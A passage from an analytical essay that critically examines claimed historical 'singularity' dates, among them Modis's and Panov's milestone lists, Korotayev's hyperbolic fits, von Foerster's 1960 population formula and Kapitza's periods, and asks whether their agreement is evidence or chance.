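Korotayev's curve doesn't use importance directly, but his rate relies on the same assumption because it counts each milestone as one, whether that milestone stands for one event or a dozen.

Modis also rescaled the thirteen lists before comparing them. He gave each milestone less importance when a list had many for a given period, so that all lists contributed the same total complexity over the same stretch of time. This is a sensible way to compare detailed lists with sparse ones, but it also guarantees that they lie at about the same height on a chart. Modis saw the lists corroborate each other on such a chart, where only their similar slopes count as evidence.

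He assigned an average error to milestones with a single entry, which affected the choice between his two curves. The table shows what each curve implies for the most recent intervals.

| Interval begins | Years in the Modis list | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1460 | 315 | 276 | 210 |
| 1775 | 125 | 130 | 108 |
| 1900 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| 1950 | 45 | 29 | 42 |

Only the last of these intervals clearly favours the logistic curve, and it begins with a milestone whose error Modis had to assign. A larger error would have weakened the case for that curve. Modis gives the two fits confidence levels of 70% and 30%, so both are statistically acceptable, although they imply opposite futures.

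### Panov's selection and tolerance

Panov admitted there is "no exact method" for selecting biospheric revolutions, and he let any date move by up to 30% of its distance from the present.

He thought high accuracy unnecessary. He was right for his purpose, which was to estimate how long chemistry had taken to produce life (five to seven billion years). That estimate hardly depends on the recent dates, but a singularity date depends almost entirely on them.

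For the information revolution of 1950, the tolerance is about 16 years either way. Panov means the move of most workers in industrial countries into services and information, which took decades, so 1934 or 1966 would not be absurd. With C and β held at Korotayev's values, a date of 1934 puts the limit in about 2033, and a date of 1966 puts it in about 2015.

The tolerance covers only the dates, and adding or removing an event can have a larger effect. For example, only the Modis list has a milestone in 1900. Adding it to the Panov list moves the limit from 2027 to about 2009, again with C and β held fixed. Removing it from the Modis list moves the limit from about 2030 to about 2051.

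| Milestone in 1900 | Limit for the Modis list | Limit for the Panov list |
|---|---|---|
| As the compilers decided | 2030 | 2027 |
| In both lists | 2030 | 2009 |
| In neither list | 2051 | 2027 |

The dates are therefore close together only because Modis and Panov disagreed about 1900. If they had agreed, either way, the dates would be more than 20 years apart. Neither could have intended this, since neither had seen the other's list. But the two-year gap is hard to regard as a measurement of anything, because it depends on a disagreement about whether the aeroplane was a turning point.

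### Korotayev's data

Korotayev explains his choices more fully than most authors do. He had a good reason to fit the chart whose dates he could trace, but he found another chart more convincing, and nobody knows what singularity date that one would have given.

Korotayev also followed Kurzweil in leaving out the Big Bang, a choice he calls reasonable. Including it would hardly change t*, because events that old have almost no weight, but it would raise the question of where the law begins, since the intervals in the early universe grew longer. His use of midpoints also has little effect. Panov dates steam and electricity to between 1830 and 1840, and using either end of that range instead of 1835 moves the limit by less than a year.

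The choice between Panov's two versions looks just as minor. Korotayev used the Russian one, which doesn't cite the *Britannica*, "for the sake of 'the purity of experiment'". Using the other version's dates would change the result by less than a year.

But the English list also lacks the 1991 entry, so it has no interval after 1950. It gives a limit of about 2048 when C and β are held at Korotayev's values. He explains his choice of version by the sources, not the extra entry, and nothing suggests that he chose it for its date. Simmons and colleagues would still want both results reported.

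### Different fits to the same list

Even with the list settled, the date depends on the method:

| List | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modis list | Modis's logistic curve | Fastest change around 1990, no singularity |
| Modis list | Modis's exponential curve | No milestones left after about 2026 |
| Modis list | Korotayev's hyperbola | Singularity in 2029 |
| Panov list | Panov's straight line | Singularity in 2004 ± 15 years |
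| Panov list | Korotayev's hyperbola | Singularity in 2027 |

The two methods give singularity dates for the Panov list that are 23 years apart. The dates are compatible, given how uncertain both are, but this gap is more than ten times the gap between the dates that one method gives for two different lists.

Panov's method uses each event's position in the sequence, so adding an event in the deep past changes the position of every later one. In Korotayev's method, an extra event changes only the interval it divides. The methods would agree on an ideal sequence, but on a real list they average out the irregularities differently.

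About half of the 23 years comes from the value of C. Panov's reduction factor of 2.67 corresponds to a C of 1.6. With that value, the 41 years from 1950 to 1991 give a limit of 1950 + 1.6 × 41, or about 2016, instead of 2027 with Korotayev's C.

The exponential date for the Modis list also depends on where the count starts. Modis first counted from 2000, but the dates in his later update imply that he had switched to counting from the internet milestone of 1995. In that case, the same series ends in about 2020.

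Researchers can also choose what counts as agreement. Modis fitted a logistic curve to Richard Coren's list, got a midpoint around 1860, and called this "exceptionally good agreement" with his own date of 1990. Korotayev notes that Panov's date of 2004 is very close to the 2005 singularity that he and his colleagues had found in estimates of world economic output. If Korotayev had kept Panov's method, he could have reported that match. Gelman and Loken describe this situation, in which a different result would also have looked like confirmation.

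### Whether the pattern survives

This variety can also count in favour of the law, because every version shows change speeding up over billions of years and something special happening between about 1990 and 2030. A defender could say that a pattern that appears under such different methods must be robust.

Disagreement among analysts can look worse than it is. In one project, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive, which suggested wide disagreement. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the standardized estimates were close to zero, between −0.037 and 0.037.

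In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) gave 174 teams data on blue tits and eucalyptus trees. Some teams found strong effects, some found weak ones, and some found the opposite of the average trend. A result can hold up in one respect but not in another, so each part of the claim needs to be tested separately.

The acceleration appears in both lists with every method, regardless of whether 1900 or 1991 counts as a milestone. The singularity date is much less robust. Its 40-year spread is as long as the last interval in either list, though tiny compared with the history of life, and the logistic fit has no singularity.

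Getting the same result from several fits also doesn't test the lists themselves for bias. If Modis's bins or Panov's periods spread the milestones evenly over logarithmic time, every curve fitted to them will show the same acceleration. Testing for that bias requires choosing the events in a different way.

### Choosing events by a rule

In *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history* (2007), the anthropologist Robert Aunger accuses earlier researchers of deciding that the intervals between events must shrink in a regular way and then selecting events that fit. He calls this "scale first; find events later". He also says the canonical milestones, which range from the first orangutan to the invention of zero, belong to no common category.

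The charge is too strong for Modis and Panov. Neither reports rejecting an event because it missed the line, and most of Modis's entries come from people who weren't trying to fit events to a line. But Aunger is right that neither had a criterion that another compiler could use to produce the same list.

Aunger's own criterion comes from thermodynamics. A transition must begin with a new way of capturing energy, which leads to a new form of organisation and then to new means of controlling it. For the steam engine, the organisations are the democratic nation-state and the corporation, and the means of control are canals, roads and railways. He took candidates from authoritative sources in each discipline and found 16 transitions, from the first atoms to nuclear power. He looked at the timing only after he had identified them. The gaps between transitions lengthen from about 200 million years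 to more than 9 billion before life appears on Earth, then shrink to 20 years.

Aunger doesn't calculate a singularity date, but his table has enough dates to calculate one. Fitting Korotayev's equation to the 13 transitions since the first cells gives an exponent β within 0.01 of 1 and an R² of about 0.998. The fitted singularity date is about 1963, with an uncertainty of about 20 years.

This is good evidence for part of Korotayev's claim, because Aunger set out to avoid the faults of the earlier lists and the resulting list still fits a hyperbola almost perfectly. But the fit is evidence against Korotayev's date, since it puts the singularity more than 60 years earlier. Aunger's last three transitions begin in 1850, 1910 and 1960, so the equation puts the singularity just after the list ends.

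The near-perfect curve also needs some caution, because Aunger's rule leaves a lot to judgement. An energy innovation counts if it leads to a new, lasting and recognisably different form of organisation, and compilers could disagree about which innovations do. By his figures, the flow of energy per gram rises fivefold between the medieval watermill and the steam engine, but by only 17% between the first tool kits and compound tools such as the bow and arrow. A rule that required the flow to double would remove at least four of the 13 transitions. Aunger also knew about the earlier claims of regular acceleration when he chose his events.

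Other rules for choosing events produce other lists. *On Trends and Periods in Big History* (Aunger, 2024) reports that big historians still disagree about whether there have been 8, 12, 19 or 28 periods. Aunger puts Modis, Panov, Kurzweil and Korotayev in a "curve-fitting school" and leaves them out of his comparison because they don't explain why a new period begins. He does include Tyler Volk's approach, which counts a new level whenever existing things combine into a larger whole, as cells combine into animals. Volk's twelve levels end with farming villages and states. They don't include the steam engine or the transistor, so nobody could get a singularity date in the 2020s from that list.

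A stricter test would have different people choose the events and fit the curve. A rule for choosing events, with a fixed threshold, would be published first, and several compilers who had never heard of the singularity would then apply it. The analyst would report the date from every reasonable curve, including those that have no singularity. Simmons and colleagues ask authors who exclude observations to also report the result with them included, and ask reviewers to check that findings don't depend on arbitrary decisions. For the existing lists, that would mean publishing the dates with and without the milestones of 1900 and 1991, using both Panov's method and Korotayev's.

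The outside lists Modis used, such as Sagan's, are the closest so far to independently compiled ones. Their compilers had no reason to care about his curve, but the lists barely cover the last two centuries, so they can't settle the singularity date.

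## Whether world population growth is a third independent source

World population doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which events were turning points. If it followed the same curve towards the same limit as the milestones, it would be better evidence than a third list. Korotayev found that it did, and he writes that this strengthened his belief in the law.

### The formula of 1960

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 population estimates for dates from the time of Christ to 1958. They checked whether the estimates were independent and dropped those that seemed to repeat others. Modis did not do this with his source lists.

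Most models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the reverse for humans, because people communicate and can cooperate against nature. If twice as many people grow at twice the percentage rate, the result is a hyperbola. They used least squares to find its three constants:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically differs from the estimates by about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his time, could have predicted the limit to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

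The decimal 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, the date in the title of von Foerster's paper. The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

Korotayev compares this date with his own dates of 2029 and 2027. The exponents also agree, with all three within 0.01 of 1. As Korotayev points out, the population fit was made before he was born, so his fitting procedure can't have produced this match.

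However, the milestone curve gives a rate, in milestones per year, while the population curve gives a size. Population growth in people per year follows a steeper curve, with the square of the remaining time in the denominator. So the match needs an explanation of why the number of people should rise in proportion to the rate of milestones.

### Fomin's link

Fomin (2020) argues in *Сквозная гиперболическая эволюция от биосферы до техносферы* that the match is no coincidence. The ideal sequence that begins in 1200 and converges on 2000 illustrates the argument. If the population in any year is 8 billion divided by the number of years left until 2000, it is 10 million in 1200, 20 million in 1600, 40 million in 1800, 80 million in 1900 and 160 million in 1950. The population doubles from each milestone to the next, and the intervals between milestones halve.

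This also works in reverse. If the population is hyperbolic and a milestone occurs each time it has grown by a fixed factor α, the intervals must shrink by α and converge on the same limit. With n as the number of the milestone and A and k as constants:

N = A/(t* − t) and N = k·αⁿ

together give

milestones per year = 1/[ln α · (t* − t)]

Fomin tests this on Panov's human milestones, using averages of several population reconstructions. From 10,500 BC onwards, the population grows by an average factor of 2.5 between milestones, and the intervals shrink by an average factor of 2.7. Fomin doesn't list a population factor for the step from 40,000 to 10,500 BC, but it is about nine by his figures. Including it would raise the average population factor to 3.4.

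Equal factors alone explain little, because any two hyperbolas with the same limit have them. Korotayev takes a mechanism from the economist Michael Kremer. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce inventions twice as fast, and those inventions allow a larger population.

We can check this by counting person-years, the number of people alive multiplied by the years they live through. If each person-year is equally likely to produce a milestone, every interval between milestones should contain roughly the same number of person-years. The last column below is calculated from Fomin's population figures, assuming steady percentage growth within each interval.

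| Interval | Population at start (millions) | Length (years) | Person-years (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 10,500 BC | 1.1 | 29,500 | 120 |
| 10,500 to 3500 BC | 10 | 7,000 | 160 |
| 3500 to 750 BC | 45 | 2,750 | 190 |
| 750 BC to AD 500 | 98 | 1,250 | 180 |
| 500 to 1500 | 200 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1500 to 1835 | 435 | 335 | 240 |
| 1835 to 1950 | 1,126 | 115 | 200 |
| 1950 to 1991 | 2,523 | 41 | 150 |

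The longest interval is about 700 times the shortest, but the number of person-years in each interval varies only by a factor of 2.5. This is better evidence of a connection than the 0.997 correlation Korotayev reports between population and the milestone rate, because any two series that stay low for millennia and then rise sharply together will correlate strongly.

If the connection is real, the two series are two views of one process, and Korotayev describes them in almost those words. Their agreement would still give us more confidence in both, as when two thermometers in one room agree. It would suggest that Panov's human milestones track something real, such as the growth of technology, but it would not show that a second, separate process obeys the same law.

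Human population data also don't cover the billions of years before humans. Fomin tries to fill this gap with "evolutionary units", which are species in biological evolution and kinds of human activity later. He argues, for example, that the rate at which sedimentary rock built up between 472 and 72 million years ago follows the logarithm of the time left until 2037. But he took 2037 from his own fit to population data. Over such a long span, a date 10,000 years later would fit the rock data just as well, so they provide no evidence for 2037.

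That fit also gives a date ten years away from the 2027 limit Fomin uses for Panov's milestones. He sets the difference aside and concedes that the choice of milestones is largely subjective.

### Kapitza's periods

The Panov list may be linked more directly to population, because for human history Panov followed the periods that Kapitza published in 1996 as part of his population theory.

Kapitza started from the hyperbola of 1960 and changed it so that it never reaches infinity. In his version, the number of people added per year is

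C/[(T₁ − t)² + τ²]

where T₁ is the year of fastest growth and τ is 42 years, a constant that stands for the human lifespan. The τ² makes almost no difference in antiquity, but it keeps growth finite when t reaches T₁. It also moves the critical date from about 2027 to 2007. Kapitza tried other values of τ, from 20 to 55 years, and got dates between 1998 and 2025.

He then divided the past 4.4 million years into twelve periods. The first lasts 2.8 million years, which is 67,000 × 42 years, and both numbers come from his fit to population data. Each later period is shorter than the one before by a factor of e (about 2.718). The table compares some of his periods with this rule and with Panov's dates.

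| Kapitza's period | Length he gives (years) | Length by the rule | Kapitza's start | Panov's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelles | 380,000 | 381,000 | 600,000 years ago | 650,000 years ago |
| Acheulean | 140,000 | 140,000 | 220,000 years ago | 400,000 years ago |
| Mousterian | 51,000 | 52,000 | 80,000 years ago | 125,000 years ago |
| Ancient world | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2000 BC | 3500 BC |
| Middle Ages | 1,000 | 940 | AD 500 | AD 515 |
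| Modern | 340 | 350 | 1500 | 1500 |
| Recent | 125 | 130 | 1840 | 1835 |

Eleven of the twelve lengths are within 6% of the rule. So Kapitza took the names of the periods from archaeology and history, but their lengths are rounded values from the population model. This explains why his ancient world begins in 2000 BC, about a thousand years after the first Egyptian dynasties. He argued, though, that the traditional periods were already spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and he cited Diakonoff for the same observation.

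Anyone who mistook these periods for an ordinary chronology could easily find another singularity date that agrees with the others. The last period runs from 1965 to 2007, and if later periods kept shrinking by a factor of e, they would converge in about 2031. The agreement with the population date would not be independent evidence, because the periods come from the population model.

Panov did not simply copy Kapitza's dates. He includes the Axial Age, which Kapitza does not, and he dates the Acheulean, the Mousterian and the ancient world much earlier than Kapitza does. The dates that agree best, around 500, 1500 and 1840, are conventional, and he could have found them in Diakonoff. The two dates that largely fix the limit of 2027, 1950 and 1991, are not boundaries in Kapitza's scheme. The singularity date in Panov's list therefore did not come from the population model.

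Kapitza's scheme may have influenced the spacing in Panov's list. Panov calls it "funny" that his reduction factor of 2.67 is so close to e, and Korotayev shows how elegant the equations become if it is exactly e. If Panov chose his prehistoric periods with Kapitza's scheme in mind, the closeness may just reflect Kapitza's choice of e. The Modis list doesn't draw on Kapitza, so this doesn't affect it.

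### How much anyone knows about ancient populations

Population has been measured only for the last few centuries, and in much of the world only for the last one. Kapitza quotes estimates of 1 to 5 million people for 35,000 BC and 100 to 250 million for the time of Christ. The 1960 formula gives 95 million for AD 1, just below the second range.

Nobody counted the world's population in those years, so demographers multiply the area that people lived in by a plausible density. They often fill the gaps between dates by assuming a rate of growth. A figure filled in this way can't confirm a growth curve, because it was calculated from one. Milestones can enter the estimates too. If a demographer assumes that farming feeds many more people per square kilometre than hunting, the estimated population will rise after the Neolithic revolution because of that assumption. Such assumptions may produce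 some of the regularity in the early rows of the person-years table.

Kononov, in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона*, concludes that the classic results on hyperbolic growth rest almost entirely on estimates for 1650 to 1970. He argues that in other periods population followed other laws and growth alternated with stagnation. Vishnevsky (2018) questions whether there was a single process. He attributes the long acceleration to adding up fairly isolated populations, some of which were growing fast while others had not started or had already stopped. As more of them entered the growth stage, the world total grew faster. If he is right, the hyperbola describes the sum of many separate populations, and its limit need not mean anything for any of them.

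Inaccurate ancient population figures have little direct effect on the date because, as with the milestones, the oldest figures count least. A figure for AD 1 has about 1/700 of the weight of one for 1950 and mainly affects the exponent. For the same reason, the 2,000-year span of the data adds little support for 2027.

Even the modern data allow some variation in the limit date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, suggests that a limit around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That assessment is generous, because if such a curve passes through 3 billion in 1960, it gives about 2 billion for 1900, roughly a fifth too many.

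### What happened after 1960

The formula kept working for a while. In the table, the actual figures are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

People date the break differently because they look at different quantities. Korotayev puts it in the early 1970s, when growth began to slow relative to the curve. According to *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, the growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1962 and then fell steadily. Under the formula, the rate would have kept rising, from 1.5% in 1962 to 2.7% in 1990.

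World population, however, started above the curve and took decades to fall below it. Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says the formula was right only until the 1990s. By the end of 2025, the formula implied that the population was doubling every six months.

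The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026. Kapitza's modified curve was much more accurate than the hyperbola. Its forecast of 8.75 billion for 2025 was about 6% too high.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date at which world population would become infinite if it kept growing as before. They did not predict that this would happen, and they called for birth control to prevent it. Korotayev therefore says that von Foerster in some respect did discover a singularity in human history, the period in which growth stopped accelerating and began to slow. This gives the formula too much credit, because growth had to leave the curve before 2026 (an infinite population is impossible), and nothing in the formula implied that it would do so half a century early.

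The failure shows that a close fit to past data is weak evidence about the future, though it doesn't show that the earlier fit was false. A curve can describe the past well and stop applying when its causes change, as they did when people began to have fewer children. The paper reassured readers that it was extrapolating only 4% beyond its last observation. That is true in calendar years, but on its curve the population had doubled about five times since AD 1 and still had infinitely many doublings to go.

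If the pace of the milestones depends on the number of people, as Fomin's link implies, it should have stayed near the hyperbola until the 1990s, because the population did. Both lists end in that decade, so they could not have shown the pace departing from it.

The person-years table can also be used to estimate roughly when later milestones should come. Its intervals contain about 190 billion person-years on average, and people had lived through that many again by about 2020, so the next milestone would be expected around then. The scatter in the table is wide enough to allow it at any time from about 2010 to the mid-2030s. With a population of 8 to 10 billion, later milestones would continue to arrive roughly every two decades, without converging on any date. If population growth explains the acceleration, there is therefore no longer a reason to expect a limit in the 2020s.

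## All the dates that have been derived, and the ones that are quoted

The dates 2027 and 2029 are among those people have calculated since 1909 for when history reaches a limit or its fastest pace. The calculations use turning points, population or economic output, and the resulting dates range from 1860 to 2140. How surprising it is that two of them agree depends partly on how many there were to choose from.

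### The square roots of Henry Adams

The earliest such calculation that Korotayev knows of is by the American historian Henry Adams. In an essay dated January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams divided human thought into phases and borrowed a law of squares from electricity. The length of each phase in years would be the square root of the length of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years had led to a Mechanical Phase of 300, which began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. An Electric Phase would then last about 17.5 years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would follow and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

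Adams knew that the end of the Mechanical Phase was disputable. If it lasted until 2000, the next two phases would take 20 years and four and a half, and the limit would fall in about 2025. He called the difference negligible, but this is true only of the length of the last phase, not of the date. He also thought a physicist might end the Mechanical Phase in 1870, around the time of the dynamo. His rule would then put the limit in about 1890, well before he wrote.

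The rule also gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Working in months puts the limit in 1905, and working in decades puts it in 1978. One of Adams's dates is therefore close to Korotayev's only by accident.

### Output, population and technology

Korotayev credits Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, with deriving in 1976 a limit of 2005 from world economic output. Korotayev and his colleagues later found the same year using newer estimates of output for AD 1 to 1973. According to *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, the exact figure was 2005.56, or Saturday, 23 July 2005.

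Taagepera's date of 2005 may have come from population instead. *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) reports that analysts who fitted population curves between 1958 and 1979 got limits from 2005 to 2027. Taagepera considers all these dates too late, because growth began to fall behind the older curve after 1900. His own fit to the years 400 to 1900 has an exponent of 0.70 and a limit of 1980. It matches most estimates for that period to within 5%, but for 1960 it gives 4.2 billion people instead of 3.0 billion.

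In *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020), Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev suggest 2106 as a possible singularity date for technology. Korotayev gave this date a margin of 20 to 30 years in an interview with Technology Networks, *Have Technological Advances Peaked?* He said the team divides history since 40,000 BC into four production cycles of six phases each. The first three lasted 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, and he expects the present one, which began in 1955, to last 135 to 160. The lengths shrink by factors of roughly 3, 18 and 3.5, far from the constant factor of an ideal sequence, and the last factor depends on his forecast.

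Korotayev also said in the interview that a singularity had occurred in 2018 and that a new acceleration would begin around 2030. An expanded version of the study by Grinin and others attributes such fluctuations to the long cycles, in which breakthroughs accumulate before improvements spread. But that explanation still leaves two singularity dates for technology, 88 years apart.

### The full table

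The table also includes Sergey Grinchenko's date of 1981, which he derived from turning points in evolution and, like Korotayev, interpreted as the start of a slowdown.

| Derived | By | Data | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Adams | Phases of thought | Square roots | 1921 or 2025 |
| 1960 | Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | World population, AD 1 to 1958 | Hyperbola | 2026.87 |
| 1976 | Taagepera | World output, or possibly population | Hyperbola | 2005 |
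| 1996 | Kapitza | World population | Hyperbola that stays finite | 2007 (fastest growth) |
| 1998 | Coren | 13 transitions since the Big Bang | Steadily shrinking distances | 2140 |
| 2001 | Grinchenko | Turning points in evolution | His own method | 1981 |
| 2002 | Modis | Modis list | Logistic curve | 1990 (fastest change) |
| 2002 | Modis | Modis list | Exponential curve, which he rejected | 2026 |
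| 2002 | Modis | Coren's transitions | Logistic curve | 1860 (fastest change) |
| 2003 | Panov | Panov list | Straight line through logarithms | 2004 ± 15 |
| 2003 | Schmidhuber | History of computing | Halving intervals | 2040 |
| 2006 | Korotayev and colleagues | World output, AD 1 to 1973 | Hyperbola with squared denominator | 2005 |
| 2014 | Taagepera | World population, 400 to 1900 | Hyperbola | 1980 |
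| 2018 | Korotayev | Modis list | Hyperbola | 2029 |
| 2018 | Korotayev | Panov list | Hyperbola | 2027 |
| 2020 | Fomin | World population | Hyperbola | 2037 |
| 2020 | Grinin and colleagues | Technology since 40,000 BC | Hyperbola | 2106 ± 20 to 30 |
| 2020 | Korotayev, in the interview | Technology | Not explained | 2018 |

Some of these dates are less precise than they look. In his paper on the convergence of history, Schmidhuber writes "between 2030 and 2040" in the introduction and "around 2040" near the end.

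Coren's 2140 comes from a footnote. Modis reprints Coren's list with the last two transitions, printing and digital computing, 695 and 195 years before 2140, and doesn't say why. The reason is probably that 2140 makes the sequence regular, with each transition on average about 4.5 times as far from 2140 as the next one. Counting the last two from 2000 instead would raise the final ratios to about 7 and 10. So 2140 serves as t* in Coren's list.

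Modis got 1860 from the same list because his curve reaches its midpoint at milestone 12.83. Milestone 12 is printing, in 1445, and milestone 13 is digital computing, in 1945, so the midpoint falls 83% of the way through a 500-year gap. Moving it by a tenth of a milestone would change the date by 50 years. In Modis's own list, where the gap is 45 years, the same shift would change the date by less than five years.

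The table omits work by Widdowson (2020) and Faixat (2022), which Korotayev cites, and David Roodman's extrapolation of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Some recent publications, such as Korotayev's 2025 reprint, repeat dates without deriving new ones.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, also take 2027, 2029 and the population date from earlier work. They add a possible mechanism, in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Ten elements allow 1,023 combinations, so growth soon becomes explosive. If time is continuous, the model produces Korotayev's hyperbola and a singularity. If time advances in steps, the numbers become enormous but remain finite at every date, so there is no t*. They think real systems resemble the stepwise version, so they advise caution about predictions from the continuous one.

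### The dates that get quoted

The abstract of Korotayev's 2018 article gives 2029 for the Modis list, 2027 for the Panov list and 2027 for world population. The other dates (Panov's 2004, Grinchenko's 1981, the two dates of 2005 and both of Adams's) appear later in the article, several of them in footnotes. A reader who stops at the abstract will think that everyone who derived a date got nearly the same one.

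Korotayev also finds a partner for almost every date he mentions:

| Date | What he compares it with | Gap in years | His description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, Modis list | Kurzweil's forecast of human immortality, 2029 | 0 | "simply identical" |
| 2029, Modis list | Kurzweil's singularity, 2045 | 16 | "not so much different" |
| 2027, Panov list | World population, 2026.87 | 0 | "just the same" |
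| 2004, Panov's own fit | World output, 2005 | 1 | "very close" |
| 1981, Grinchenko | Turning point in population growth, 1973 | 8 | "correlates very well" |
| 2025, Adams | Population and the Panov list, 2027 | 2 | "not so far at all" |

Each comparison is accurate, but the gap counted as a match ranges from less than a year to 16 years. Adams's 1921 is the only date in his discussion that is not matched with another. So many dates were available, including some for different kinds of events, that a new result would have been likely to match at least one.

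Nazaretyan narrowed the set in a different way, by claiming that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil had reached a "unanimous" mid-century result. Korotayev found that this holds for none of them. Snooks did not try to calculate a singularity. Kurzweil took the trend in the milestones to be exponential and did not formally extrapolate it. Panov calculated a date of 2004, and 2050 is about three times his margin of error away from that. Nazaretyan even reproduced a chart from the Russian article in which Panov gives the 2004 date.

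Kurzweil's 2045 is the only mid-century date among the three, and he derived it from computing power. Drum summarised the argument in Washington Monthly in 2005. A $1,000 computer could then match an insect's brain, and it would need about a billion times more power to match a human brain, which Kurzweil expected in about 20 years. Intelligent machines would then design better machines much faster than people could, leading to the singularity in 2045. This argument doesn't use the milestones, so neither 2045 nor Kurzweil's 2029 can confirm a date derived from them.

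### How often dates match by chance

Suppose ten dates fall at random over 70 years. They form 45 pairs, and the two dates in any pair have a 5.6% chance of falling within two years of each other. On average about 2.5 pairs will be that close, and there is a 95% chance of at least one. Someone who looks at all ten dates and reports the closest pair will therefore nearly always find a match, whereas two dates chosen beforehand would match only 5.6% of the time.

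Korotayev's main comparison is closer to the second case. He fitted two published lists in the same way and reported both results, and there is no sign that he tried other lists and kept the best pair. His comparisons with Adams, Kurzweil and economic output are closer to the first case, because he used whatever dates were available.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the real dates are not random. Analysts use the same population figures, refit each other's lists and mostly end their data at their own time. Fifteen of the 19 dates in the full table lie between 1980 and 2040. Rounded to whole years, these 15 include 14 pairs no more than two years apart, compared with about eight expected for random dates over the same period.

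However, the dates fall into two groups. One runs from 2025 to 2029 and includes the dates in Korotayev's abstract. The other runs from 2004 to 2007 and consists of Panov's own result, the two dates of 2005 and Kapitza's 2007. Someone could cite the earlier group as evidence that the limit passed about twenty years ago, and that evidence would look as varied as Korotayev's, because the four dates were derived from turning points, economic output and population.

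### Whether the dates move with the calendar

A limit fixed by a law should not drift, while one that comes from looking back should move by about one year per calendar year. The table allows a rough test between the two.

Eight of the dates were derived from turning points, in work done between 1998 and 2020: Coren's, Grinchenko's, Modis's 1990, Panov's, Schmidhuber's, Korotayev's two and the 2106 of Grinin and colleagues. They span 159 years, although the work spans only 22. A straight line fitted to the dates against the year of the work rises by 0.8 years per calendar year, with a standard error of about 2.5. That is compatible with a fixed limit, a moving one, and many other patterns.

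Adams worked almost a century earlier, so adding his essay makes the test much more precise. The slope becomes 1.2 with his date of 1921, close to the value expected for a moving limit, and 0.2 with 2025, close to the value expected for a fixed limit. The standard error is about 0.6 in both cases. Because the result depends on whether Adams's Mechanical Phase ended in 1900 or 2000, it can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

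Comparing dates from the same author or list over time removes some of the scatter but brings other problems. Between 2003 and 2018, the date derived from the Panov list moved later by more than 15 years, but only because the method changed. Schmidhuber gave 2040 in both 2003 and 2022, but by 2022 he was fitting history to that date. Modis put the fastest change near 1990 in a 2002 article. He now expects the largest jump in complexity to come from AI, so his peak has moved about three decades later in a little over two decades. That looks like a moving limit, although he also rebuilt his list.

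The singularity date can also shift when it is derived from population figures, which nobody picks from memory. Taagepera's data end in 1900 and give 1980, while von Foerster's end in 1958 and give 2027. Part of the difference comes from where each series starts, since Taagepera left out the first four centuries AD. The rest fits his explanation that growth was already slowing. When growth slows, fitting a curve that has a fixed end date to more recent data gives a later date. A shifting date would therefore not prove that memory is the cause, because a real acceleration that is ending would have the same effect.

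### A century in four billion years

Even the dates in the full table seem close together compared with the age of life on Earth. All 19 lie within 280 years of one another, less than a ten-millionth of four billion years, and most lie within 60. Defenders of the law can therefore argue that it hardly matters whether the limit is 2004 or 2106, because people with different data and methods all found that the acceleration culminates in roughly the present age.

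The last few intervals largely determine the limit, so the dates could not have fallen just anywhere in those four billion years, and their agreement is not impressive. Analysts in the 20th or 21st century who finish with intervals of a few decades will get a limit within a few decades of their own time. Coren's last interval is 500 years, and his limit is the furthest away. Adams used no geology. He got the 90,000 years of his Religious Phase by squaring 300, and his first date was still only 12 years after his essay.

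The defenders have better evidence for a weaker claim, that the past hundred years were unusual. Population and output grew faster and faster and then fell behind their curves, and because these are estimated quantities, the evidence doesn't depend on which events someone selects. But that claim doesn't need a singularity date, and dates a century apart imply very different things about the present. With Korotayev's C for the Panov list, milestones in 2020 were about four years apart if the limit is 2027 and about 46 years apart if it is 2106, which is slightly longer than the gap that began in 1950.

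## How much each further agreeing date should add

How much a second agreeing date should raise our confidence in a law of acceleration depends on what else could have made the two dates agree. A match would be surprising if the dates reflected only the list-makers' tastes, but much less surprising if they came from an artefact, a pattern produced by how people make or analyse such lists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can quantify this difference.

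### Odds and likelihood ratios

For two competing hypotheses, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

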